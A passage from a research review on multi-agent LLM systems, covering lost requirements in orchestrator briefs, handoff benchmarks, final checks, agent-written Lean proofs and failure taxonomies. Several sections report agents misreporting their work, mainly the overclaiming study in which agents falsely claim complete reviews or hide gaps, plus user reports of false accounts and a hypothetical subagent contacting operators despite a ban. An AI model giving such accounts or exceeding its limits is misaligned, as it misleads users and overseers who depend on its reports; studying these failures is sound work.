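In both studies, the agent worked for a user, so the exact rates may not apply to subagents. A subagent with no way to ask questions won't ask any, even if the model otherwise would. But a subagent that can ask has less reason to avoid interrupting than an agent working for a user, because an orchestrator can answer in seconds and often already has the missing requirement in its context.

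The difference between visible and invisible gaps should also apply to briefs written by orchestrators, because it depends on what the instructions contain, not on who wrote them. A subagent that isn't given a goal has an obvious reason to ask for one, but a subagent that isn't told about a prohibition may not notice that anything is missing. Letting subagents ask questions is worth doing, but it will probably recover few of the constraints that an orchestrator leaves out.

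### Facts that arrive and go unused

Even a complete brief can fail if the subagent doesn't use what it contains. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that take over another agent's unfinished work.

In 739 synthetic tasks, GPT-5 did the first part and one of six other models took over. The second model received either the most recent part of the transcript or a structured note of the same length. GPT-4.1 wrote the notes, which listed the facts, commitments, finished actions and remaining work.

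In one task, the first agent had already updated the delivery address for an order, and only a final report remained. The handoff was either a structured note or the recent transcript, and both recorded the update. With the note, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and submitted the report. Qwen 3.5 Plus updated the address again and never submitted the report with the note, but did submit it with the transcript.

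Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which both the structured notes and the recent transcripts explicitly recorded the finished update and the address. Across the six models, agents repeated the update in two of 114 runs with structured notes and in none with recent transcripts. Both repeats, one by Qwen and one by DeepSeek V3.2, occurred in the same task. The result shows that an agent can act against a correct fact it has received, but not that agents often do.

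In the bus report, the Gothenburg brief might include a price in euros and a note that the orchestrator has already converted it. If the subagent converts it again, the price will be badly wrong even though the brief was right.

A broader comparison gives stronger evidence that agents don't always use what they receive. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 739 tasks with five kinds of context and counted how often it met every scoring criterion:

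| Context | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Expected final state | 85.3% |

Even when the handoff kept the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one criterion in 42% of tasks. Its average score was 94.5 out of 100, so it usually missed only a few of the 8 to 17 criteria for each task. The last row is close to giving the model the answers, but the gap suggests that agents have trouble working out from a long record which requirements currently apply.

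A fork could have the same trouble with the bus report. If the user had first set a limit of 3,000 words and later reduced it to 2,000, the fork would inherit both messages and have to apply the later one.

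## Merging results and declaring the task complete

When the subagents stop, the orchestrator has to combine their reports and decide whether the task is done. It usually sees only their final messages, so it doesn't know which pages a subagent read or how the subagent arrived at a number unless the subagent includes that in its report.

*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework that breaks a question into a tree of smaller ones, gives its orchestrator the objective for one part of the tree, the returned reports, a list of work in progress and the remaining budget. After each round, the orchestrator sends out more work, waits or terminates. It may terminate when the reports contain a complete answer that a separate verifier has confirmed, or when it has no new way to find evidence. Stopping in the second case is sensible, but a run can then end without a confirmed answer, and the user will know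 this only if it is stated in the final text.

### Five fulfilled briefs and a failed report

Suppose all five subagents in the bus example received one-line briefs like the one for Kraków. Each follows its brief and truthfully reports that it has finished. The orchestrator marks the five subtasks as done, merges the reports and tells the user that the work is complete.

The orchestrator has checked each report against its brief. The user cares about a different check, of the merged report against the original request. Let y₁ to y₅ be the reports, b₁ to b₅ the conditions in the briefs, M the merged report and r₁ to r₇ the user's requirements:

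- reports against briefs: b₁(y₁) and … and b₅(y₅)
- merged report against the request: r₁(M) and … and r₇(M)

Passing the check against the briefs guarantees that the merged result meets the user's seven requirements only if the briefs together imply all seven and the merge doesn't break any of them. The one-line briefs imply none, so a report can satisfy its brief and still fail every requirement. Checking the reports more strictly against the same briefs wouldn't help.

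In this invented run, all seven requirements fail, but the merged report doesn't reveal all the failures:

| Requirement | What went wrong | Can a reader of the merged report find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources from 2025 or later | Kraków relies on a 2023 article | Yes, from the date of the source |
| Official sources only | The article is from a trade magazine | Yes, from the citation |
| Prices in euros | Kraków's price is in złoty | Yes |
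| Estimates marked | Hamburg's price per bus is a budget divided by an order, with no label | No, it looks like any other price |
| One definition of "bus" | Kraków counts trolleybuses and Zurich doesn't | Only if both sections say what they counted |
| 2,000 words | The report has 2,600 | Yes, by counting |
| No contact with operators | The Kraków subagent sent an email | Only if the report cites the reply |

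A final check against the request therefore finds four of the seven failures from the text alone. To find the other three, the checker may need the subagents' calculations, their notes on what they counted, or a log of their actions.

The check also has to use the user's own words. If compaction has already removed the ban on contacting operators, the orchestrator will check the remaining six requirements and find nothing missing.

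If every brief included the rules on dates, sources and currency, the orchestrator could check each report against its brief and send back any section that broke those rules before merging. It would still need to look at the reports together to check the total length and whether the definitions were consistent.

### Errors introduced by rewriting

An orchestrator can also introduce errors into correct reports. It often rewrites them to remove repetition and fit them into one answer, and can easily drop a label such as "estimated".

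Fu-Hinthorn (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, measured the effect of this rewriting for LangChain, using GPT-4o on 100 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. The test compared three designs:

- a single agent with all the tools and instructions
- a "swarm", in which agents transfer the conversation to each other and the active one replies directly to the user
- a "supervisor", which delegates to subagents and is the only agent allowed to reply

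To make the setting harder, Fu-Hinthorn added up to six unrelated domains, such as a pharmacy and a restaurant, each with its own instructions and 19 tools. The single agent's score fell sharply with two or more of these domains. The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor throughout, and Fu-Hinthorn attributed most of the supervisor's errors to "translation", meaning that it paraphrased a subagent's answer incorrectly when relaying it to the user.

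An early version of the supervisor had done much worse. Fu-Hinthorn let it forward a subagent's answer word for word, removed its delegation messages from the subagents' contexts, and tried different names for the delegation tool. Together these changes raised the score by nearly 50%. The post doesn't give a separate figure for each change, so forwarding alone may account for much less of the gain.

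Each question needed only one subagent, so the supervisor had nothing to merge and could have copied the answer. It still introduced errors, which suggests that merging several answers is riskier, although GPT-4o is now a very old model. Forwarding is also a limited remedy, because an orchestrator can't forward five city reports unchanged and also keep to 2,000 words.

A final reply could misstate a result even when the system has verified it. In the system described in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a verifier accepts an operation as complete only if it can point to evidence in the record of the tool call. A model then writes the final reply from the accepted records, the unfinished operations and the reason for stopping. The software checks the reply's format but not every claim in it, and the paper acknowledges that its guarantees don't cover whether the reply is faithful.

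### Delegation and undisclosed gaps

Even a careful orchestrator needs to know what its subagents left undone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents disclose such gaps. The agents received five review tasks, such as a security audit of 100 files and a sprint plan based on 519 documents. Each task contained one to four planted defects, and all its files fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested.

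The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of a tool call by the main agent or a subagent. This is lenient, since one line is enough. If any file remained unread, the review was incomplete, and a model judge classified the agent's final message and saved report:

- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.
- **Omission:** it didn't mention the gap.
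- **Explicit overclaim:** it falsely claimed to have read everything.

Smyth and colleagues call a review misleading if it falls into either of the last two groups. In the main test, 12 models chose whether to delegate. They left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading.

A controlled experiment then isolated the effect of delegation. Six models did each of the five tasks 20 times with subagents prohibited and 20 times with subagents required, for 1,200 runs in total. The prompts were otherwise identical. Each cell gives the result without subagents, then with them:

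| Model | Lines read | Planted defects reported | Incomplete reviews, of 100 | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.6% → 82.6% | 27.7% → 53.7% | 74 → 57 | 60.8% → 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% → 98.9% | 69.7% → 95.7% | 28 → 6 | 75.0% → 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.3% → 97.6% | 54.7% → 75.7% | 57 → 22 | 64.9% → 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.6% → 86.8% | 44.7% → 58.7% | 61 → 22 | 95.1% → 90.9% |
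| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.4% → 72.2% | 41.3% → 51.3% | 75 → 64 | 93.3% → 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% → 86.0% | 61.7% → 82.7% | 47 → 24 | 95.7% → 100% |
| All six | 67.0% → 87.3% | 49.9% → 69.6% | 57 → 32.5 | 80.7% → 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews. Every model read more and reported more of the defects. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 of 600 because far fewer reviews were incomplete, although Sonnet 5's misleading reviews rose from 45 to 48.

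But agents that used subagents were less likely to tell the user when a review was incomplete. They admitted the gap in only 12 of 195 incomplete reviews, compared with 66 of 342 for agents without subagents. The difference came mostly from the Claude models, since the GPT models almost never admitted a gap with or without subagents. The figure for Opus 5 with subagents is based on only six reviews.

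When agents delegated, explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, while omissions rose from about 20% to 44%. One likely reason is that the orchestrator saw only its subagents' reports and often didn't know the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues combined what the orchestrator and its subagents read, so their figures can't show whether an orchestrator hid a gap or repeated a subagent's false claim.

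Incomplete reviews with subagents also had smaller gaps. Based on the average share of files read, they missed about 8% of the files, compared with about 23% without subagents. An agent may be more likely to overlook or ignore a small gap, so the two disclosure rates are for failures that aren't equally serious.

In the main test, agents that falsely claimed that their review was complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

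The exact rates probably don't apply to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mostly against Claude Opus. The judge seems reliable, though. It classified each incomplete review from the main test eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a pre-release review in which Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal records. According to Mythos 5's review, the draft didn't mention that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 could relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future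 assessments. It has since reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed tasks, although that result isn't specific to delegation.

Some orchestrators do verify what they receive. In one infrastructure review, Fable 5 delegated part of the reading to a subagent, which found a disabled fraud alarm. Fable 5 said it had independently verified the major findings before including them, and it stated in its final message which parts it had read itself and which it had delegated. Users can judge such a report much more easily than one that only claims full coverage.

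### What final checks catch

Several 2026 systems add a last check against the user's original request. *PIVOT* (2026) makes the agent reread the question just before it answers and mark whether the answer meets each stated requirement. The paper's reason is that agents often miss requirements even after good planning, particularly when a question has several parts or asks for a specific format. If the answer misses a requirement, the agent has to note it and give the best answer it can. *HTN-Orchestrate* gives this check to a separate verifier, which receives the proposed answer, the original task and the supporting reports.

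*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a check helps. The system splits an everyday request into up to six subtasks and does them in order. Later subtasks receive the earlier answers and files, but not the full record of how the system produced them. After the system merges the results, a verifier compares the product with the original request, the subtask answers and the attached files. If it finds a defect, the system repairs that part and checks again.

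They tested four versions on 104 tasks from AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark that scores finished work such as reports and slide decks from 0 to 1:

| Version | Average score | Perfect scores | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor checking | 0.771 | 52 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 54 | 38.1 |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 51 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 53.6 |

The final check added only 1.7 points when the system split the task. Without splitting, scores rose 3.3 points with the check, which took only about two minutes per task, but some of that gain is probably due to chance. That version repaired only about 4% of the tasks, so to explain the whole gain, the repairs would have had to turn almost complete failures into nearly perfect results.

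In the version with both steps, the verifier passed 95 of the 104 products on the first attempt and sent the other nine for repair, after which six passed. Only 58 products earned a perfect score, so at least 37 of the 95 that passed on the first attempt had some fault that the benchmark penalised. A pass from this verifier was therefore weak evidence that the work was fully correct. Not all of these faults were missed requirements, because the benchmark also scores factual accuracy and logic.

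Frequent repairs weren't a sign of good results either. With Qwen3.6-27B as the underlying model, the system repaired 56.7% of its products but scored only 0.613.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user wanted changes to a slide deck about the language of flowers, including new text, an image and the removal of one slide. The system split this into research and editing, and the editing subtask failed with a file error. The verifier detected that the deck was missing, and the repair step produced it. This failure was easy to catch, since a check that every subtask had succeeded would also have caught it. A deck that exists and looks finished but still contains the slide the user wanted removed would be harder to catch, and the study doesn't report how often the verifier caught such omissions.

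A verifier can also fail by concluding that there are no problems because it found none. *VERAS* (2026), a system for planning and scheduling problems, avoids this by keeping violations separate from requirements it hasn't checked. A program tests the proposed decisions against constraints reconstructed from the original task and records which requirements its tests covered. A separate "challenger" then investigates the requirements that need more examination.

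The same separation would work for the bus report. A verifier with only the merged text could mark the word limit as broken and the ban on contacting operators as unchecked. The orchestrator would then know to check the Kraków subagent's log, or at least to tell the user that it hadn't confirmed whether the subagent followed the ban.

### Formal proofs as a contrast

Teams of agents that write formal proofs have a much stronger check on the merged result. They write in Lean, a programming language in which theorems are stated exactly and a program called the kernel checks every step of each proof.

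In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. In 11 days, the agents produced a proof that uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

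The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Each entry is a theorem whose proof may rely on the theorems below it. Anthropic says earlier attempts failed because the agents quickly lost track of the project's state.

A theorem statement in this tree works like a strict brief. An agent can't close the entry by proving something similar, because Lean will reject the proof. The larger proof uses the smaller theorem exactly as stated, so merging needs no paraphrase. If the smaller theorem is too weak, the larger proof fails. The agents usually reviewed statements before working on them, which caught several false ones early. One false lemma passed a review on the last day, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove it.

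Even so, closing every entry wasn't enough to finish the project. Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, taking the theorems below it as given, so in principle two theorems could rely on each other and both pass although neither was proved. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the team that this was not yet the acceptance test. The team still had to recompile the whole tree from source, match every proof to its statement, and confirm that the tree contained no circular dependencies or extra assumptions. The finished proof passed Lean's check. The bus orchestrator declared its report complete because all five subtasks were closed, without an equivalent check of the whole report.

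Agents can also use this kind of check to find errors that people missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in one published argument and used a different route in their proof.

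### Proving the intended statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. This risk was small for Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement is short and uses only whole numbers and powers, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The classification of finite simple groups leaves more room for error because its statement depends on definitions of several large families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in a definition could change what the theorem means without making the proof invalid.

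Lu and colleagues ran into this problem in their physics project. Their theorem concerns matrix-product states, a compact way to describe the quantum state of a chain of particles. A mathematician can normalise such a description in either of two ways, but in general not in both at once. The agents assumed both normalisations, which made the theorem easier to prove. Lean accepted the result, but it covered a much smaller class of states than the researchers intended.

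In another case, the agents replaced a comparison of chains of every finite length with a comparison as the length approaches infinity. Lu and colleagues also warn about theorems that are true only because nothing can satisfy their assumptions. The kernel accepts proofs of these theorems even though they are useless.

One of the team's automated reviewers compared each Lean theorem with a readable outline of the proof and with the published papers, partly to check that the agents hadn't added stronger assumptions. The researchers still needed six rounds of human review of the outline to find the unintended statements. After they pointed out the extra normalisation, the agents restored the full theorem themselves, but had to reorganise many earlier arguments that depended on it. Lu and colleagues found that such corrections took the most work, because the unintended assumption had entered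 early and the agents had built many later results on it.

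## How often handoff failures appear in agent traces

Experiments on delegation usually set up conditions in which a requirement can get lost, so the loss rates they measure don't show how often this happens in ordinary runs. Another approach is to collect traces of agent systems at work and label what went wrong in each. The best-known such dataset has 1,642 traces and 14 types of failure. None of the 14 types matches handoff loss, and the published percentages are easy to misread.

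### How researchers built MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Starting without a list of failure types, six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems and noted whatever went wrong. They grouped and refined these notes until more reading produced no new types. The work took each expert over 20 hours.

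Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. By the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but it comes from a few traces and from people who had settled the definitions together. On two systems not used to develop the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

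OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full dataset. When its prompt included worked examples, its agreement with the human experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its own labels were correct. These figures pool all 14 failure types, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy on the rare ones, including the type closest to handoff loss.

### What the percentages count

MAST groups its 14 types, which it calls modes, into three categories:

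| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
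| | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | 6.2% |

The figures add up to 100%, and one trace can have many labels, so each figure must be a share of all the failure labels, not of traces. In 400 traces from two open models, o1 applied 1,887 labels. It marked 217 traces for disobeying the task specification, which is 54% of the traces but only 11.5% of the labels.

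*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) reports that 75.3% of traces in the full dataset contain at least one failure mode. System design issues appear in 58.1% of traces, inter-agent misalignment in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%.

The largest mode under inter-agent misalignment is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which could happen in a system with only one agent. The category's frequency therefore doesn't mean that handoffs failed in half of the runs. The estimate by He that about one brief in 16 goes off target uses the whole category, so it also includes failures that may not involve a handoff.

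These figures come from the third version of the paper. An earlier abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes a dataset of "1000+" traces and calls the first category "specification issues". The category includes repeated steps and agents that don't know when to stop, so it is broader than the lost requirements its name suggests.

### Withheld information

Information withholding is the failure mode closest to handoff loss. Cemri and colleagues define it as an agent's failure to share important information it has that could affect other agents' decisions. In their example, a phone agent knows what format the username must have for a login but doesn't tell the supervisor agent. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the task fails after repeated failed logins.

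Here the subagent had the missing detail and the orchestrator needed it, whereas a brief carries information from the orchestrator to the subagent. Because this failure mode covers both directions, even a perfectly accurate count of it would include cases that are not handoff losses.

The count also depends on a close choice between two labels, information withholding and reasoning-action mismatch. In HyperAgent, a system for fixing software bugs, a planner sends requests to a navigator that searches the code. In one run, the navigator worked out a possible fix for the Matplotlib library but sent the planner only code snippets. The annotation for that run includes information withholding. In another run, the navigator worked out a fix for a tool called Pylint but sent the planner only a description of the code. Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate reasoning-action mismatch. Either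 label is defensible, but information withholding accounts for 0.85% of labels and reasoning-action mismatch for 13.2%.

### Disobeying a requirement or never receiving it

The label for disobeying the task specification is based on whether the system did what the user asked, not on whether the agent that did the work had the requirement in its context. A subagent that received the rule about euros and ignored it would get the same label as one that never received it, although a better brief could help only the second.

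A failure in ChatDev, which simulates a software company, is a fairly clear case of the first kind. A user asked for a Wordle game that picks a new word each day "without having a fixed word bank", but the program still had a fixed list. ChatDev's standard prompts include the customer's task in every role's instructions, so the programmer agent almost certainly had the requirement. The compliance agent in AppSci-Bench that never read its contract is a case of the second kind, because its coding subagent never received the field name. A MAST annotator could reasonably label both failures as disobeying the specification.

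One lost requirement can also produce several labels. Suppose the orchestrator leaves the rule about euros out of the Kraków brief. An annotator could mark:

- information withholding, because the orchestrator had the rule and didn't share it
- failure to ask for clarification, because the subagent didn't ask about the currency
- disobeying the task specification, because the report gives prices in złoty
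- incomplete verification, because nobody compared the report with the request

Adding up these modes would count the same requirement four times. It would also include many failures unrelated to briefs, such as a ChatDev chess program that passed review but broke when someone ran it. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can have several root causes. They also warn that modes with similar symptoms tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and that an automatic annotator may confuse them.

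In the 400 traces from open models, o1 applied the label "loss of conversation history" 70 times, and 69 of those were for CodeLlama-7B, a small and weak model. The count may therefore be better evidence about that model than about how often compaction in current tools removes requirements before the orchestrator writes its briefs.

A run can also succeed despite receiving a failure label. Cemri and colleagues give label rates for successful and unsuccessful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and the percentages fit a sample of 22 successes and 38 failures. On that reading, o1 marked six of the successes and eight of the failures for disobeying the specification, so a slightly larger share of successful runs received that label. Information withholding appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues suggest that it is a critical fault, but the percentages correspond to only two runs.

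### The systems and models behind the traces

About 83% of the traces come from MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2. MetaGPT passes work from one software role to the next. ChatDev moves through fixed phases, with two roles talking in each. The AG2 traces mostly show two agents discussing a mathematics problem. None of these setups has an orchestrator that decides how to split the request and then writes a new brief for each part.

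AppWorld, HyperAgent and Magentic-One are closer to an orchestrator with subagents, since each has a central agent that directs specialists. Together they account for 255 traces, or 16%. The handoff count excludes the remaining system, OpenManus, because no agent in it briefs another.

The models are also old, and the newest dates from early 2025. GPT-4o produced 721 of the traces, and the rest come from GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. MAST is still useful as a vocabulary, but its percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for current orchestrators.

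### Failures that users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines users' experience instead of traces. The researchers collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and developed a 23-category taxonomy called MANDATE. GPT-5.1 found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. The researchers set it to avoid false alarms, and its average recall on a sample of 95 posts was only 0.66, so it probably missed many other failures.

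The most common complaint, at 15.4% of failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Agents violated explicit instructions in 13.0% of failures, departed from an agreed plan in 11.5%, and gave false accounts of what they had done in 10.3%.

MANDATE has no category for a requirement lost on the way to a subagent. Its only category about subagents, "unsanctioned delegation", covers agents that start unnecessary subagents or give them too many permissions, and accounts for 0.6% of failures. The gap makes sense because users see the result and seldom read the briefs. A user who found złoty in the bus report would complain that the agent had ignored an instruction, whether the orchestrator left the rule out or the Kraków subagent disregarded it. Some of the 13.0% are therefore probably handoff losses, but the posts don't show how many.

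The 13.0% is close to MAST's 11.8% for disobeying the task specification, but this is a coincidence. The 13.0% is a share of complaints, while MAST's figure is a share of labels, and neither is a rate per task. Mittal and colleagues warn against using the Reddit shares to estimate prevalence. They also showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had encountered. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had encountered it, yet it made up 1.3% of the failures in the posts.

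Participants also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. If that holds for lost requirements, users will tend not to report the more serious ones. For example, a user who mistook an unlabelled estimate in the bus report for an official price would not complain about it on Reddit.

In the posts, the group of categories that includes instruction violations fell from 31.4% of reported failures to 20.7% over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. But complaints about wasted time and resources grew over the same period, which alone would reduce the share of everything else.

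### Traces from 2026 systems

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models in a simulated company with 11 agents. Each agent could use only the tools for its own role and had to delegate everything else in writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, completing 62% of the 300 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7%.

In the traces, Yu and colleagues found agents that failed to delegate, delegated too early, or passed on too little information. Several agents asked a knowledge-base specialist to create or update an article without including the text. In one case, the specialist asked for the text, but the sender's process ended without supplying it. This would be a handoff loss if the sender had the text. In another case, a developer agent never fetched some database code from a shared drive, so the finished file contained only a placeholder comment. This would not be a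 handoff loss, because the developer agent never had the code.

Yu and colleagues consider delegation failures a central source of errors, and one comparison supports this. The knowledge-base specialist had the worst results of the operational roles, but it did considerably better when it received a task first than when it depended on other agents. The tasks may have differed between the two positions, so handoffs may not explain the whole gap.

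The same traces include clear cases in which an agent received a requirement but carried it out incorrectly. One request named two people, Alice Carter and Bob Davis, and asked an agent to record "the former" as the caller. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, had the full request but misread "the former" as a name and searched the company directory for a user called "Former Former".

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studied three coding tools in current use: Codex (running on GPT-5.4), Claude Code (on Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (on Kimi K3). In all three, a main agent decides during the run whether to start subagents and what to tell them. Each tool ran 354 tasks with and without access to subagents, for 2,124 runs in total. Allowing subagents changed the share of tasks solved by between −11.9 and +2.3 percentage points.

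They also labelled complete traces by hand, with a kappa of 0.77, and identified 28 failure patterns in four categories: task orchestration, execution governance, global context management, and shared state and merging. These systems are much closer to an orchestrator with subagents than ChatDev is. Handoff loss would probably fall under global context management, but that category could also include other problems with the information agents have.

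One of their cases shows why annotators have to read the briefs. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. The main agent divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, told each which commands to write, and gave them the common interface. It then waited for all 20 to finish, assuming they could run for two hours. Only two had reported when time ran out. One important command was missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. The main agent had assigned the missing command to a subagent that never finished it, but someone who looked only at the program might suspect that the main agent had forgotten to assign it.

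### Naming the agent and the step at fault

Research on failure attribution goes beyond labeling failures and tries to find where a run went wrong. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes the problem as a function that takes the system's configuration, the user's request and the trace of a failed run, and returns one agent and one time step. According to *Dittany* (2026), Zhang and colleagues formulated the task this way and introduced the Who&When dataset for it.

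*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives a precise definition of the decisive step. It is the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

The agent that acts at step t* is responsible for the failure.

Applying this definition to lost requirements can easily put the blame on the wrong agent. If the orchestrator leaves the ban on contacting operators out of the Kraków brief, the run can still succeed as long as the subagent doesn't email one. Failure becomes inevitable only when it sends an email, so under the definition the error is the subagent's, even though it never received the rule. If the orchestrator leaves out the rule about euros, it can still convert the prices during the merge, so the decisive step is the delivery of the unconverted report. In both cases, a count based on t* would not identify the brief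 as the source of the failure.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run often has several plausible explanations, so attribution should give a set of steps with a reason for each. That suits the Kraków email better, since an annotator could list both the brief and the email. *ASCon* (2026) also allows several answers, and its model predicts the faulty agents, their faulty steps and the types of failure together.

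People don't always agree on the cause either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 traces using four categories derived from MAST. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62, and all three picked the same point in the trace 73.9% of the time. A fourth annotator reviewed the labels and changed the set of categories for 21% of the traces. Agreement on a failure as specific as handoff loss could be higher with a strict definition, or lower if annotators have to guess what the orchestrator knew.

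Even an undisputed error may not have caused the failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined systems in which agents debate a question over several rounds. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. Accordingly, *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that consult a stronger model, doesn't treat MAST's error labels as causes.

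A more convincing test is to change the suspected step and rerun the task, as the DoVer method does. For a handoff, researchers would add the missing requirement to the brief, change nothing else, and see whether the result improves over several runs.

### What a direct count would record

To count handoff losses directly, annotators would have to follow individual requirements instead of labelling whole runs. Srivastava and colleagues did this for one field name in AppSci-Bench. A general version would need a separate record for each requirement and each subagent that needs it, covering:

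- the requirement in the user's own words, and where the user or a standing instruction stated it
- whether the orchestrator still had it in its context when it wrote the brief
- whether the subagent received it intact, weakened or not at all, before doing the work that depended on it
- whether the subagent's report met it
- whether the finished work met it

The third entry has to cover every route to the subagent, including later messages, a copied conversation and files such as CLAUDE.md. Otherwise annotators would count a loss where the subagent had the rule from another source. The answers then separate failures that MAST can combine under one label:

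| Orchestrator had it | Subagent received it | Finished work met it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Loss before the brief |
| Yes | No | No | Handoff loss |
| Yes | Weakened | No | Possible damage from the wording |
| Yes | Yes | No | Error in the subagent's work or the merge |
| Yes | No | Yes | Omission without harm |

The last row means that annotators also have to read successful runs.

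A requirement such as "one definition of bus throughout" needs an extra entry recording whether the orchestrator chose a definition. If it did not choose one, the fault lies in how it split the task.

Researchers would also have to say whether their percentage is of entries or of runs. If the orchestrator omits only the rule about euros from the Kraków brief, it omits one of the 25 entries that the five briefs need, or 4%. But if every run contained one such omission, 100% of runs would be affected.

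All of this depends on access to the briefs, so outside researchers couldn't do it with encrypted records like the sample in OpenAI's guide.

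## Models of what each handoff costs

If a user states eight requirements and each independently has a 95% chance of surviving the orchestrator's brief, all eight reach the subagent with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If that subagent then writes an equally reliable brief for its own subagent, the probability that all eight survive both briefs falls to 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%.

The calculation shows how quickly small risks add up, but omissions probably aren't independent.

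### Omissions that come together

An orchestrator that reduces a request to its topic drops several requirements at once, so some briefs will lose many requirements and others none. If a request has eight requirements and each has a 95% chance of surviving the handoff, the average loss is 0.4 requirements per brief, however the losses are distributed. But the chance that all eight survive can be anywhere from 60%, if no brief loses more than one, to 95%, if every brief loses all or none. The PerspectiveGap results suggest that omissions cluster somewhat, since GPT-5.5 wrote flawless sets of briefs more often than it would have if omissions were independent.

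The same omission can also appear in every brief. If the orchestrator drafts one brief for the bus report and changes only the name of the city, any rule missing from the draft is missing from all five. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model of shared failure that fits this case, although they apply it to repeated attempts at one task. With probability ρ, a single random outcome applies to every attempt. Otherwise, each attempt has its own outcome. For a rule that each of five briefs has a 5% chance of omitting, the model gives:

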